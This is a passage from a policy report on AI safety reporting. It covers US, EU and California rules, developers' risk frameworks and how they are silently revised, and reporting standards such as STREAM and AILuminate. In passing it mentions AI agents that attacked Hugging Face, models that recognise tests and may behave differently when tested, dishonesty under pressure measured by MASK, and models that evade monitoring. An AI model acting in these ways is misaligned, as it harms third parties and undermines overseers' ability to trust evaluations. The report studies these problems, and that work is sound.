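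Trahan can more easily strengthen the bill since Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

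Technology companies want one national rule. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of an industry trade group, warned that states could define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he gave the example of online age verification, where some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they can keep. That problem hardly arises for frontier safety reports, because the three states use nearly the same definitions and a single system card can satisfy them all. It could get worse if other states wrote their own versions. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who took part in the debate, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols.

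A federal law that blocked stronger state rules could make reports less useful to researchers. It might stop New York from asking for details of test procedures, or Illinois from requiring machine-readable summaries, without imposing similar requirements itself. A federal minimum would let states keep experimenting with stronger rules. Either kind of law could require a common test, but the published descriptions of the FRONTIER Act don't mention one.

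## What has changed since the EU duties began to apply?

Since August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published new documents on how they manage severe risks, and all three now cover the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires. There is much less evidence that their published test results have become comparable. It is also hard to tell how much of the change the EU caused, because California's law took effect in the same period.

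### What developers already did

Many of the practices in the Code predate it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with what more than a dozen companies had already published, including frameworks and model cards. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

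A developer that describes outside testing in a 2026 system card may therefore be continuing an earlier practice. But a relevant passage doesn't prove that a company carried out a measure, and Stelling and colleagues didn't assess compliance. Five companies is also a minority of more than a dozen, and many of the others may have published nothing on a given measure. The Code probably had more room to change those companies' practices than the leaders'.

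### New documents for new laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the framework that California law requires and the public summary of the longer framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own policy, and that framework can go further than the law requires.

The new framework covers all four of the Code's risks. For manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and does not publicly describe the risk tiers. It thinks monitoring after release may work better against this risk than testing before release. The other risks have three tiers each, and the top tier for cyberattacks closely matches the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework.

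OpenAI also put California's figures for deaths and property damage into its definition of systemic risk, although the EU Code contains no such figures. It gives them as examples of severe harm, not as a minimum, so smaller harms can still count.

OpenAI records its results for each model in a Model Report, which it equates with California's transparency report. This is odd, because California's report is public and the EU's normally isn't. OpenAI says it also publishes details in system cards or other reports at launch, so the card probably serves as the public version under both laws. The framework doesn't mention a separate public summary of the Model Report. A researcher who looked only for a document called "Model Report" could miss what OpenAI had published, and one who found the card would struggle to tell which parts of a long document came from the report.

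Anthropic also separates its legal document from its voluntary policy. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced the legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December, about two weeks before California's law took effect. The announcement listed the same risks as OpenAI's framework except manipulation. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, reproduces Anthropic's changelog, which lists "nascent risk tiers" for manipulation in March 2026. By July, Anthropic listed manipulation among the risks the framework covers. The legal document had the wider scope, because the thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy covered neither manipulation nor cyberattacks.

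Anthropic and OpenAI both number their risk tiers, which makes their documents look more alike than they are. Both have a Tier 2 for loss of control, but Anthropic's concerns the automation of research and development, while OpenAI's describes a model that matches human experts on complex tasks and can reliably evade monitoring. Readers would therefore learn very little from a statement that a model from each company had "reached Tier 2".

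xAI's framework shows the clearest change. The version that xAI (2025) dated 30 December, two days before California's law took effect, was for that law. xAI (2026) replaced it on 30 June, about a month before EU enforcement began.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law or code cited for the risks | California's law | EU Code |
| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | The Code's four risks |
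| Named tests | Several, including a virology test and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges | None |
| Limit on dangerous answers | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry requests | No number |
| Limit on dishonesty | Dishonest less than half the time on MASK | No number |

MASK is a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI's old limit was lax, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass, but anyone could have run the test and checked whether xAI was keeping to it. In the June version, xAI promises only to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin.

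The Code still requires xAI to define measurable risk tiers, so xAI may have given the regulator numbers that it no longer publishes. xAI also names manipulation as one of four main risks, but it is the only one without its own section. However, xAI had already assessed manipulation in its April system card for Grok 4.20.

xAI's June framework and OpenAI's, published a month earlier, share two identical consecutive sentences about residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. In both, the company promises to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". xAI may have copied the wording, or both companies may have used a common template, such as the one from METR (2025). OpenAI's framework describes most of its tiers, but xAI's contains no tiers.

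According to Zhu, Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025 and April 2026, Microsoft in February 2026 and Meta in April 2026. Microsoft used to promise to discuss how to improve its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve months, and writes in its changelog that it made the change "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU Code requires a review at least every twelve months, so the legal minimum seems to have led Microsoft to relax a stricter practice of its own.

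Some signatories have published less. Zhu's collection includes only one framework from Amazon, dated February 2025, before the Code was final. Mistral isn't among the twelve developers in the collection.

### System cards after August 2025

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best baseline for public test results because it covers models from just before the duties began. In that edition, only four of 13 companies published risk results at launch. Researchers would need to score newer models on the same items to measure the change directly.

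Since the EU duties began to apply, developers have added some information and removed some. Anthropic, for example, added harder safeguard tests, but Simula found that the company had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra a month after EU enforcement began, but the card still omits the number of attempts for three of the five tests examined earlier. OpenAI may well have given these numbers to the AI Office, but that doesn't help the public interpret the published figures.

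Developers of more dangerous models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have more to test and explain regardless of what the law requires. Comparing the length of older and newer cards, or the number of tests in them, would therefore be a poor way to measure the law's effect. It would be better to check whether developers now describe each test more fully, for example by reporting sample sizes more often.

### Changes that readers can't easily see

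Developers rarely say exactly how they have changed their frameworks. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers, one commitment at a time. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly the developer promised to keep it.

For eight of the pairs, the developer had published a changelog or an announcement describing the revision. Zhu checked what a reader could learn from it about each of the 392 material changes:

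| What the reader could learn | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| That a commitment or group of commitments changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64% "silent" changes combines the bottom two rows. In one example from September 2025, Google DeepMind changed the threshold for a model that speeds up AI research. The old version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the new one refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but a doubling is easier to measure than a "substantial" acceleration.

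When developers changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it about 75% of the time (230 of 307 changes in Zhu's table). If the 173 new commitments are included, the share falls to 48% of 480 changes. Neither percentage shows whether a framework became safer overall, because a minor new promise counts as much as the loss of an important one.

There is no sign that developers became clearer after the EU duties began. Under Zhu's stricter definition, 56% of material changes were silent in the two revisions before August 2025 that came with an explanation, compared with 68% in the six after that date. Two earlier revisions are too few to show that the practice got worse.

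The study has a serious weakness because Zhu was the only human coder. Claude models did the first pass and the repeat checks, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules, settled the disagreements. As Zhu refined the coding, the share of changes that developers didn't mention at all fell from 53% to 30%, while the headline figure fell only from 67% to 64%. The headline figure therefore looks more robust than the 30%.

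The figures also leave out some of the best and worst practice. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every change for five of its revisions, and xAI made four revisions for which Zhu found no explanation. None of these nine revisions count towards the 64%. The last of the xAI revisions, in June 2026, dropped the company's numerical limits. It is one of 44 changes that are material by Zhu's definition. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification, but its law doesn't define "material".

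When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it argued that California's law ensures developers can't "quietly" abandon their commitments. The law makes this harder, but the justification it requires doesn't have to list every change. Anthropic publishes a changelog for its framework, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

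The AI Office can now compare the full texts of a developer's successive frameworks, even if the developer has published only a summary. Signatories to the Code must send the office each updated framework within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

### Developers outside the leading companies

Very few cards on Hugging Face mention the AI Act. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications created up to 2 September 2026. They searched for the Act's name, abbreviation and number, and two people independently classified every match. After they removed false matches, such as cards that used "aia" as the code for the Arosi language, 1,394 cards remained, or 0.033% of the total. The share among model cards alone is about 0.05%.

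These percentages are poor evidence about compliance. The law probably doesn't require safety test reports for most models on the platform, and a card can contain everything the law requires without naming the law. The search also missed statements in other languages. Because the study covers the cards at only one point in time, it can't show whether mentions became more common after August 2025.

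Of the 1,394 cards, 1,129 (81%) contain statements about compliance or responsibility under the Act, often only a sentence or two long. Some owners claim that their model complies, and others tell users that compliance is the users' responsibility. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that the statements focused more on who was responsible than on how anyone had complied. A reader would learn little from them about a model's safety.

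Some developers misunderstand the rules. One argued that its model wasn't a general-purpose model because it was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations. That number comes from the Commission's non-binding guidance, not from the Act's definition.

The law can also affect which models remain available. In an online discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, said they had retired both versions partly to prepare for the AI Act. That is a clearer effect of the law than most of the statements on cards, but retiring a model doesn't produce a safety report.

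### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one of which covered the safety and security of general-purpose models, including outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

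The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some may not have missed a deadline, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, the summary is one of the easiest duties for outsiders to check, because it is a public document and the AI Office supplies a template. If so many companies had not published one after a year, there is little reason to expect quick agreement on safety results, for which the EU provides no template. The comparison is imperfect, since companies may have avoided publishing summaries for fear of copyright lawsuits.

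A request for information is binding, but it isn't a finding that a company broke the law. If the AI Office asked every developer the same questions about outside evaluations, it could compare who had tested each model, for how long and with what access. The public wouldn't automatically see the answers.

Firms that build on a model can also prompt an inquiry. If Cedar, the invented maker of a CV-screening tool, thought its model supplier had withheld information required by the Act, it could complain to the AI Office. A well-documented complaint could lead the Office to request more information. Such complaints might eventually clarify how much a supplier must tell its customers about a model's limitations.

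### Did the EU cause the changes?

Researchers could look for the EU's influence by comparing developers that signed the Code with those that didn't. Suppose they checked system cards for the eight details needed to interpret a safety score. If signatories went from reporting four details to seven, and non-signatories from two to four, the estimated effect of signing would be one detail, the signatories' gain of three minus the non-signatories' gain of two. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally if nobody had signed.

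That assumption is doubtful because companies chose whether to sign. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, it said it had long championed the Code's principles. Such companies might have improved their reports even without the Code. Or they might have had less left to improve, in which case the comparison would understate the Code's effect.

Zhu's counts show how misleading a simple comparison could be. The table totals the changes that five developers made to their main frameworks after 2 August 2025, in the revisions Zhu traced. It leaves out Naver, a South Korean company whose earlier framework is public only as a summary, and Anthropic's later revisions, for which Anthropic published marked-up copies.

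| Developer | Signed the Code's safety chapter | Commitments weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | Yes | 42 | 23 | 22 |
| Meta | No | 11 | 13 | 57 |

Meta, the only one of the five that didn't sign the Code, added by far the most commitments and was the only one to strengthen more than it weakened. Zhu's counts don't show that signing the Code makes frameworks weaker, because they exclude Anthropic's separate compliance framework, where it put commitments for regulators. Meta also loosened its framework in an important way. It used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and now allows release with sufficient safeguards.

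Meta isn't a true control group because it has the same duties under the AI Act as the Code's signatories, and California's law applies to it too. Comparing Meta with the signatories could at best show the effect of signing the Code, not the effect of the Act.

Chinese developers differ from the signatories in too many other ways to make a better control group. In a November 2025 comparison with the Code, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. All five developers with frameworks had one before California's law took effect, so the gap predates that law, but attributing all of it to the Code would be a mistake.

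Requirements that only the EU imposes are more informative. Harmful manipulation is the best example, because the Code requires signatories to assess it and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves it out. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic added risk tiers for manipulation, OpenAI included it in a new framework, and xAI made it a main risk. xAI cites the Code in footnotes as the source of its four risks. This is good evidence that the EU changed which risks developers cover in public, although research on persuasion may also have made them take manipulation more seriously.

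OpenAI's rules for updating Model Reports also show the EU's influence. They require OpenAI to update a report when the safety case weakens for a model subject to the AI Act. They also cite the Code for one of the exceptions to OpenAI's six-monthly reviews. These rules mainly affect what the AI Office receives, so they may have little effect on public system cards.

This method can't separate the effects of the two laws where they overlap. For example, both require developers to describe their thresholds and their use of outside testers, so better information on either could be due to California, the EU or both. xAI wrote about the risks in California's law just before that law took effect, and adopted the EU's list just before EU enforcement began. This timing fits a company responding to each deadline in turn, but two documents from one company are only weak evidence.

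Other changes have little to do with either law. OpenAI created its honeypot test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack is a better explanation than any reporting duty for that result in the GPT-6 Astra card. Anthropic and OpenAI both report scores on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, although neither the EU nor California requires developers to use those tests. Competition may be the reason, since each company can use the scores to show that its model is ahead.

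## What would a common reporting standard contain, and what would it cost?

A common reporting standard would have developers state in the same terms what each safety test measured, how they ran and scored it, and what result would have changed their conclusion. This would be fairly cheap because developers already know most of this information. It wouldn't make their scores comparable, however, because they could still run different tests. Requiring the same tests is a separate proposal that would cost more and faces stronger objections.

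If the invented developers Alder and Birch both followed a common reporting standard, readers could see that Alder's 4% attack success rate allows one attempt at each request and Birch's 20% allows ten, but they couldn't tell which model was harder to break. If Birch also had to report how many requests succeeded on the first attempt, readers could compare the two models at one attempt per request. The firms would still have used different requests, though, so finding out which model was harder to break would require a shared test.

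### What STREAM asks developers to report

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard from August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set out 28 criteria for reporting a model's results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The standard covers only chemical and biological risks. They consulted 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, but warn that it isn't sufficient for red teaming or for trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

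| Group | Criteria | Example of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, and whether anyone checked an automatic grader against people |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, its active safeguards, and the prompts and tools used |
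| Model performance | 3 | A confidence interval and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How many people took the test, their qualifications and how long they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion |

Some of the criteria are alternatives. Three apply to human graders, for instance, and another three to automatic ones.

Reviewers give a report one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point for each where it meets only the minimum, and otherwise nothing. For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or something similar, and full credit also requires the number of runs. OpenAI's virology result for GPT-6 Astra would score zero on this criterion unless one of the card's charts shows an interval, but it would score much higher on others.

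In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They award half points to recognise developers that make an honest but incomplete effort.

All the information also has to be in one document. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the test. This rule would stop developers from sending readers from one card to another, but it would make the cards somewhat repetitive.

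The criteria on interpretation go furthest beyond what developers normally publish. They cover how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, whether anyone disagreed about them, and when the developer expects its models to reach the next risk threshold. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example of good practice, a company discloses that three of the eight people on its safety team disputed the risk rating. Readers would learn a lot from this, but companies have little commercial reason to disclose it.

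STREAM treats statistical uncertainty as a basic requirement, and is stricter about it than the EU's Code of Practice. But the Code requires at least five samples from each relevant evaluation, while STREAM requires only one example question. A developer that has written a thorough Model Report should already have most of what it needs to satisfy STREAM.

### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, so the gaps in them don't mean the companies broke a promise to follow it. Newer reports may have fewer gaps.

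Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were at least partly satisfied by at least one report, and eight of those were fully satisfied by at least one. For any single test, the Claude 4 report at least partly satisfied no more than 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini report no more than five of 19. Developers could therefore improve a lot just by copying one another.

All three reports included a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google DeepMind's six chemical and biological results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. Google DeepMind had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like only a modest improvement. The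 virology comparison is unfair to the experts, however, because they took a harder version of the test.

The format of the virology test also hid how much OpenAI's models had improved:

| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one correct answer (used by OpenAI) | 59% | 59% |
| Identify every correct answer (recommended by the test's makers) | 35% | 44% |

OpenAI disclosed which format it had used, and the test's makers published their recommendation only after the o3 report came out. A note that the easier format might have reached its ceiling would have warned readers not to trust the tie. But finding the nine-point gain required running the harder format, because even a complete description of the easier one could not have revealed it.

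None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. For example, none included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or specific conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk. Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no sample, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

These scores involve some judgement. Reed and colleagues sometimes disagreed about whether a report met a criterion, and settled a few cases by majority vote. They also helped write STREAM, so they weren't neutral about its value, although they invited the three companies to challenge their assessments. They chose some of the most detailed reports available, so other developers would probably have scored lower.

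### Who ran the test, and did anyone else get the same result?

STREAM has no criterion for who ran a test or who paid them. Evaluators could fill this gap with an "audit card", published separately or as part of a system card. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws on 25 earlier works to identify six subjects the card should cover: who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

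Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 by developers and outside testers. They gave each subject two points for thorough coverage, one for minimal and zero for none. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators tested (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). According to their table, 17 of the 20 reports disclosed nothing about selection or pay.

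Such context can change how much weight a result deserves. Readers can treat Apollo Research's findings on GPT-6 Astra with caution only because they know Apollo had three days. Audit cards would also state what would make a result obsolete, such as further training of the model.

Evaluation Cards, launched in June 2026, require less work from developers. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built the software, which collects published results from many sources and links each score to a description of the benchmark and any available details of the test run. For a claim such as "99.4% on MATH", it gives the exact version, subset and metric used. It also shows whether someone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether others got a different result. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary.

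When Reuel and colleagues wrote their paper, the software covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test. The details most often missing were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Every result for AI agents lacked information on the plan and limits of the evaluation.

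Reuel and colleagues also looked at 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details and developers supplied none. The zero suggests that the software may have missed some details in developers' reports, so the result is better evidence of what readers can easily find than of what developers disclosed. Most of the collection also seems to concern capabilities, and safety tests may be documented better or worse than those.

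Independent confirmation was rare, with only one party reporting a score for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks. When different organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. The share was only 7.2% in another count in the same paper, which covered every pair with more than one reporting party. The threshold also ignores random variation between test runs, which may explain some of the differences. The evidence that scores disagree is therefore weaker than the evidence that few were independently confirmed.

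### The cost of filling in the forms

Writing a STREAM report would take time but not much new research. McCaslin and colleagues tried not to demand significantly more effort than a rigorous test already involves. They wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Their template is three pages long.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, relies on eight main biology tests. Once the alternatives are set aside, each test would need to meet up to 18 criteria, and the whole report would need to meet another five on interpretation. That makes about 150 short entries, though many would be the same for all eight tests and OpenAI could write them once. Staff who know the tests could perhaps write the entries in a few days, at a small cost compared with that of the tests themselves.

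Human baselines are more expensive. In STREAM's hypothetical example, 15 experts are paid $200 an hour for up to eight hours each, which comes to up to $24,000 before bonuses. STREAM doesn't require a human baseline if the developer explains why one wasn't feasible or useful and offers another reference point, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts.

These estimates come mostly from people who want developers to adopt the standards. *EvalCards* (2025), which is unrelated to Evaluation Cards, recommends that researchers measure how much effort reporting takes and how well readers understand the result, and compare short and long versions. Until someone does this, the claim that good reporting takes little effort will remain plausible but untested.

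Low adoption may be a bigger problem than the effort a standard requires. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have rarely taken up forms they must fill in by hand, partly because the forms duplicate work already done for system cards. Collecting the information automatically avoids this problem, but it can't recover details the developer never published.

### Running the same tests

The industry consortium MLCommons built AILuminate to give many developers' models the same safety test. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, hate and privacy. Half of its 24,000 prompts are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official grading. AI models judge the answers.

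MLCommons grades models on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent. Most grades depend on how a model's rate of unsafe answers compares with that of a reference system based on two fairly small open models. A model is Very Good if its rate is less than half the reference rate, and Poor if its rate is more than three times as high. An Excellent model must give unsafe answers to less than 0.1% of prompts. If the reference system gave unsafe answers to 4% of prompts, a model with a rate of 1.9% would be Very Good, even though it would give unsafe answers to 228 of the 12,000 hidden prompts.

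MLCommons itself published the first AILuminate grades, for models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, among others. Stanford HAI found that few developers report results on any public safety benchmark in their own documents. AILuminate has no category for loss of control or harmful manipulation, two of the four risks the Code requires developers to assess. Version 1.0 uses single prompts from ordinary users, so it doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

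Governments are also developing shared methods through an international network of government AI institutes, whose ten members include the EU, the US and the UK. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the network's joint tests of AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The UK, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, which was meant to develop shared ways of testing agents, not to publish a ranking of developers' models.

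In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which the network's members agreed. They wanted evaluators to describe each test separately, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, include estimates of uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They also thought report templates were useful, but participants in the discussions disagreed about how flexible the templates should be.

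The network completed its first guidance document in July. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI says it hopes agreement between the institutes will make evaluations more comparable. The guidance builds on a document from the US standards agency NIST, which took public comments on a draft until the end of March.

*Best Practice* (2026), the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on running existing tests with automatic grading. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards, AI agents or a model's tendencies, so it leaves out jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception, which take up much of a modern system card. The network plans to work on agents next, but so far its members have agreed most fully on the tests that were already easiest to standardise.

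The EU could also set up its own body. In November 2024, Patricia Paskov and colleagues proposed a task force on evaluation standards within the institutions that the AI Act created. They wanted evaluations to have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability (roughly, whether other people can use the test). The Code now requires the first three. Portability matters most for comparing developers, because a test that only one company can run will never become a common test.

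### The case against uniformity

Some objections to uniformity apply only to shared tests, while others apply to shared reporting as well:

| Objection | Force against common tests | Force against common reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will train to the test | Strong | Weak |
| Tests go stale | Strong unless someone keeps replacing them | Weak |
| Models recognise tests | Strong | Weak, since developers' own tests have the same problem |
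| Details help attackers or competitors | Weak if the prompts stay hidden | Strong for public reports, weak for confidential ones |
| A complete form looks like proof of safety | Strong | Strong |
| One test doesn't suit every model | Moderate | Weak |

**Training to the test.** If every developer's reputation depended on the same questions, some would train their models on them, either deliberately or because the questions had leaked into the training data. The usual remedy is to keep some questions hidden, which also helps expose the problem. If a model safely handles 98% of a test's published requests but only 90% of equally difficult hidden ones, the gap suggests that it learned the published requests rather than how to behave safely.

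This remedy is imperfect because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, as the Canadian AI Safety Institute warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED). This could raise scores on the hidden questions too, so a small gap between the two scores wouldn't prove that the developer was honest. The institute concludes that evaluators must withhold a large share of the questions. But outsiders couldn't then check those questions for mistakes, so a trusted body would have to. That body would also need a way to run the test without letting the developer record the questions, such as a contract that forbids keeping them.

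A reporting standard contains no test questions that could leak. Developers can still give empty answers, so McCaslin and colleagues avoided vague criteria. For instance, they ask about the expertise of the people who wrote a test instead of just asking how the developer created it.

**Stale tests.** A shared test becomes less useful as models improve, and if a law requires it, developers may have to keep running it long after it stops distinguishing safer models from less safe ones. The o1 and o3 results show how quickly this can happen. The remedy is to replace the questions regularly and, each time, run the old and new versions on the same few models. If those models average 95% on the old version and 70% on the new one, readers will know that a later model's 75% on the new version doesn't indicate a drop in safety. This work is routine but needs funding every year.

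Reporting standards go out of date more slowly than tests do, because the number of attempts and the choice of grader will matter for any future test. They still need occasional updates, since a form designed for question-and-answer tests has no obvious place to record an agent's time limit or internet access.

**Models that recognise tests.** Models such as GPT-6 Astra already recognise many tests, and a well-known shared test may be even easier to recognise because descriptions and examples of it will appear in training data. This could inflate every developer's score and make the scores agree even if the models behave differently in real use. Fresh scenarios and tests based on real work, such as OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks, reduce the problem but are harder to share.

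Developers' private tests have the same weakness, so it doesn't justify keeping the current variety of reports. A reporting standard could require developers to state how often a model appeared to recognise a test and whether it behaved differently when it did. STREAM has no separate criterion for this, and one would be worth adding, at least for tests of behaviour.

The most serious objection to detailed public reporting is that a detailed account of a successful jailbreak also shows readers how to carry it out, and a description of elicitation methods may reveal trade secrets to competitors. This objection has little force against confidential reports to the AI Office.

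Evaluators can avoid much of the risk of disclosing sensitive information by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The Canadian institute suggests that the public get a general account of the data and set-up, trusted bodies such as governments get more under controlled conditions, and developers get the full findings so they can fix their models. STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of its report if it gives them to an independent party, which then publishes a statement about them. For instance, OpenAI could show its elicitation methods to a government institute and publish the institute's opinion on whether they were good enough.

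Readers would then have to trust the institute instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the institute has enough time, expertise and independence. But most of the information reported under the standards isn't sensitive. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a test had 500 prompts or that its confidence interval was four points wide.

Readers might mistake a complete report for evidence that a model is safe. A developer could satisfy every STREAM criterion with a badly designed test of a dangerous model. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Evaluation Cards carry no grades or pass marks for a similar reason. A single grade from a shared test is probably even easier to misread than a complete report, because "Very Good" sounds like a verdict on the product when it is only a comparison with two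 small models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone can't justify trust, since many important details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. It calls for independent auditors to have secure access to non-public information and to choose their own metrics instead of only checking the ones a company selected. An auditor with this access could catch a false or selective answer that looked fine on a form. The paper describes four levels of assurance, of which the lowest matches the best of current practice and the two highest aren't yet feasible.

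Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could itself become a "checkbox exercise", especially if companies can shop around for a friendly auditor. They propose common terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and a body to oversee the auditors. These measures would cost far more than filling in a template, but a template can't prevent superficial audits.

Even an up-to-date and secret test may treat models unfairly, because a prompt that brings out one model's full ability may confuse another. Identical conditions can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless. The network's guidance offers a sensible compromise in which evaluators always score answers in the same way, but how they obtain the answers can depend on the purpose of the test. To find the most that each model can do, they can adapt the prompts to it.

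Alder and Birch could follow this advice with a shared set of hacking tasks and a shared grader. Each would run the tasks once with a standard prompt and time limit, and once with the best prompts and tools it could devise. The first run would show how the models compare under the same conditions, and the second would show how dangerous each might be when used by someone skilled. This would roughly double the cost of running the tasks, and each company would still have to convince readers that it had tried its best in the second run.

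## Have disclosure rules made reports comparable in other fields?

Disclosure rules in other fields have made reports more alike, but usually less than lawmakers hoped, and mainly where the rules defined what to measure and somebody enforced them. The best evidence comes from company accounts, because thousands of European firms switched to common standards at about the same time. Online platforms' reports, privacy policies, and ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct show what goes wrong when a definition or a common form is missing.

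### Company accounts

Since 2005, EU law has required companies with publicly traded securities to prepare their group accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Companies had previously followed different national rules, and lawmakers wanted investors to be able to compare them across countries. In *The effects of mandatory IFRS adoption in the EU* (2015), the British accountancy body ICAEW reviewed about 200 research papers on the change and concluded that comparability had improved on balance but remained incomplete.

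Researchers have to measure comparability indirectly. Some check whether companies choose the same accounting policies. Others check whether companies with similar share price movements also report similar profits, or whether one company's results move the share price of a similar company abroad. Yip and Young used three such measures to study 6,256 firms in 17 European countries, and comparability between countries rose on all three.

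Lang and colleagues used a comparison group and reached a different conclusion. Comparability rose among the 1,317 firms that had to adopt IFRS, but it rose even more among firms that didn't adopt it. Without the comparison group, they might have credited the law with a worldwide trend. ICAEW cautions that almost a third of the adopting firms came from Hong Kong and the Philippines, so the result may not hold for Europe. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with system cards, since developers were already copying one another's practices before the AI Act applied.

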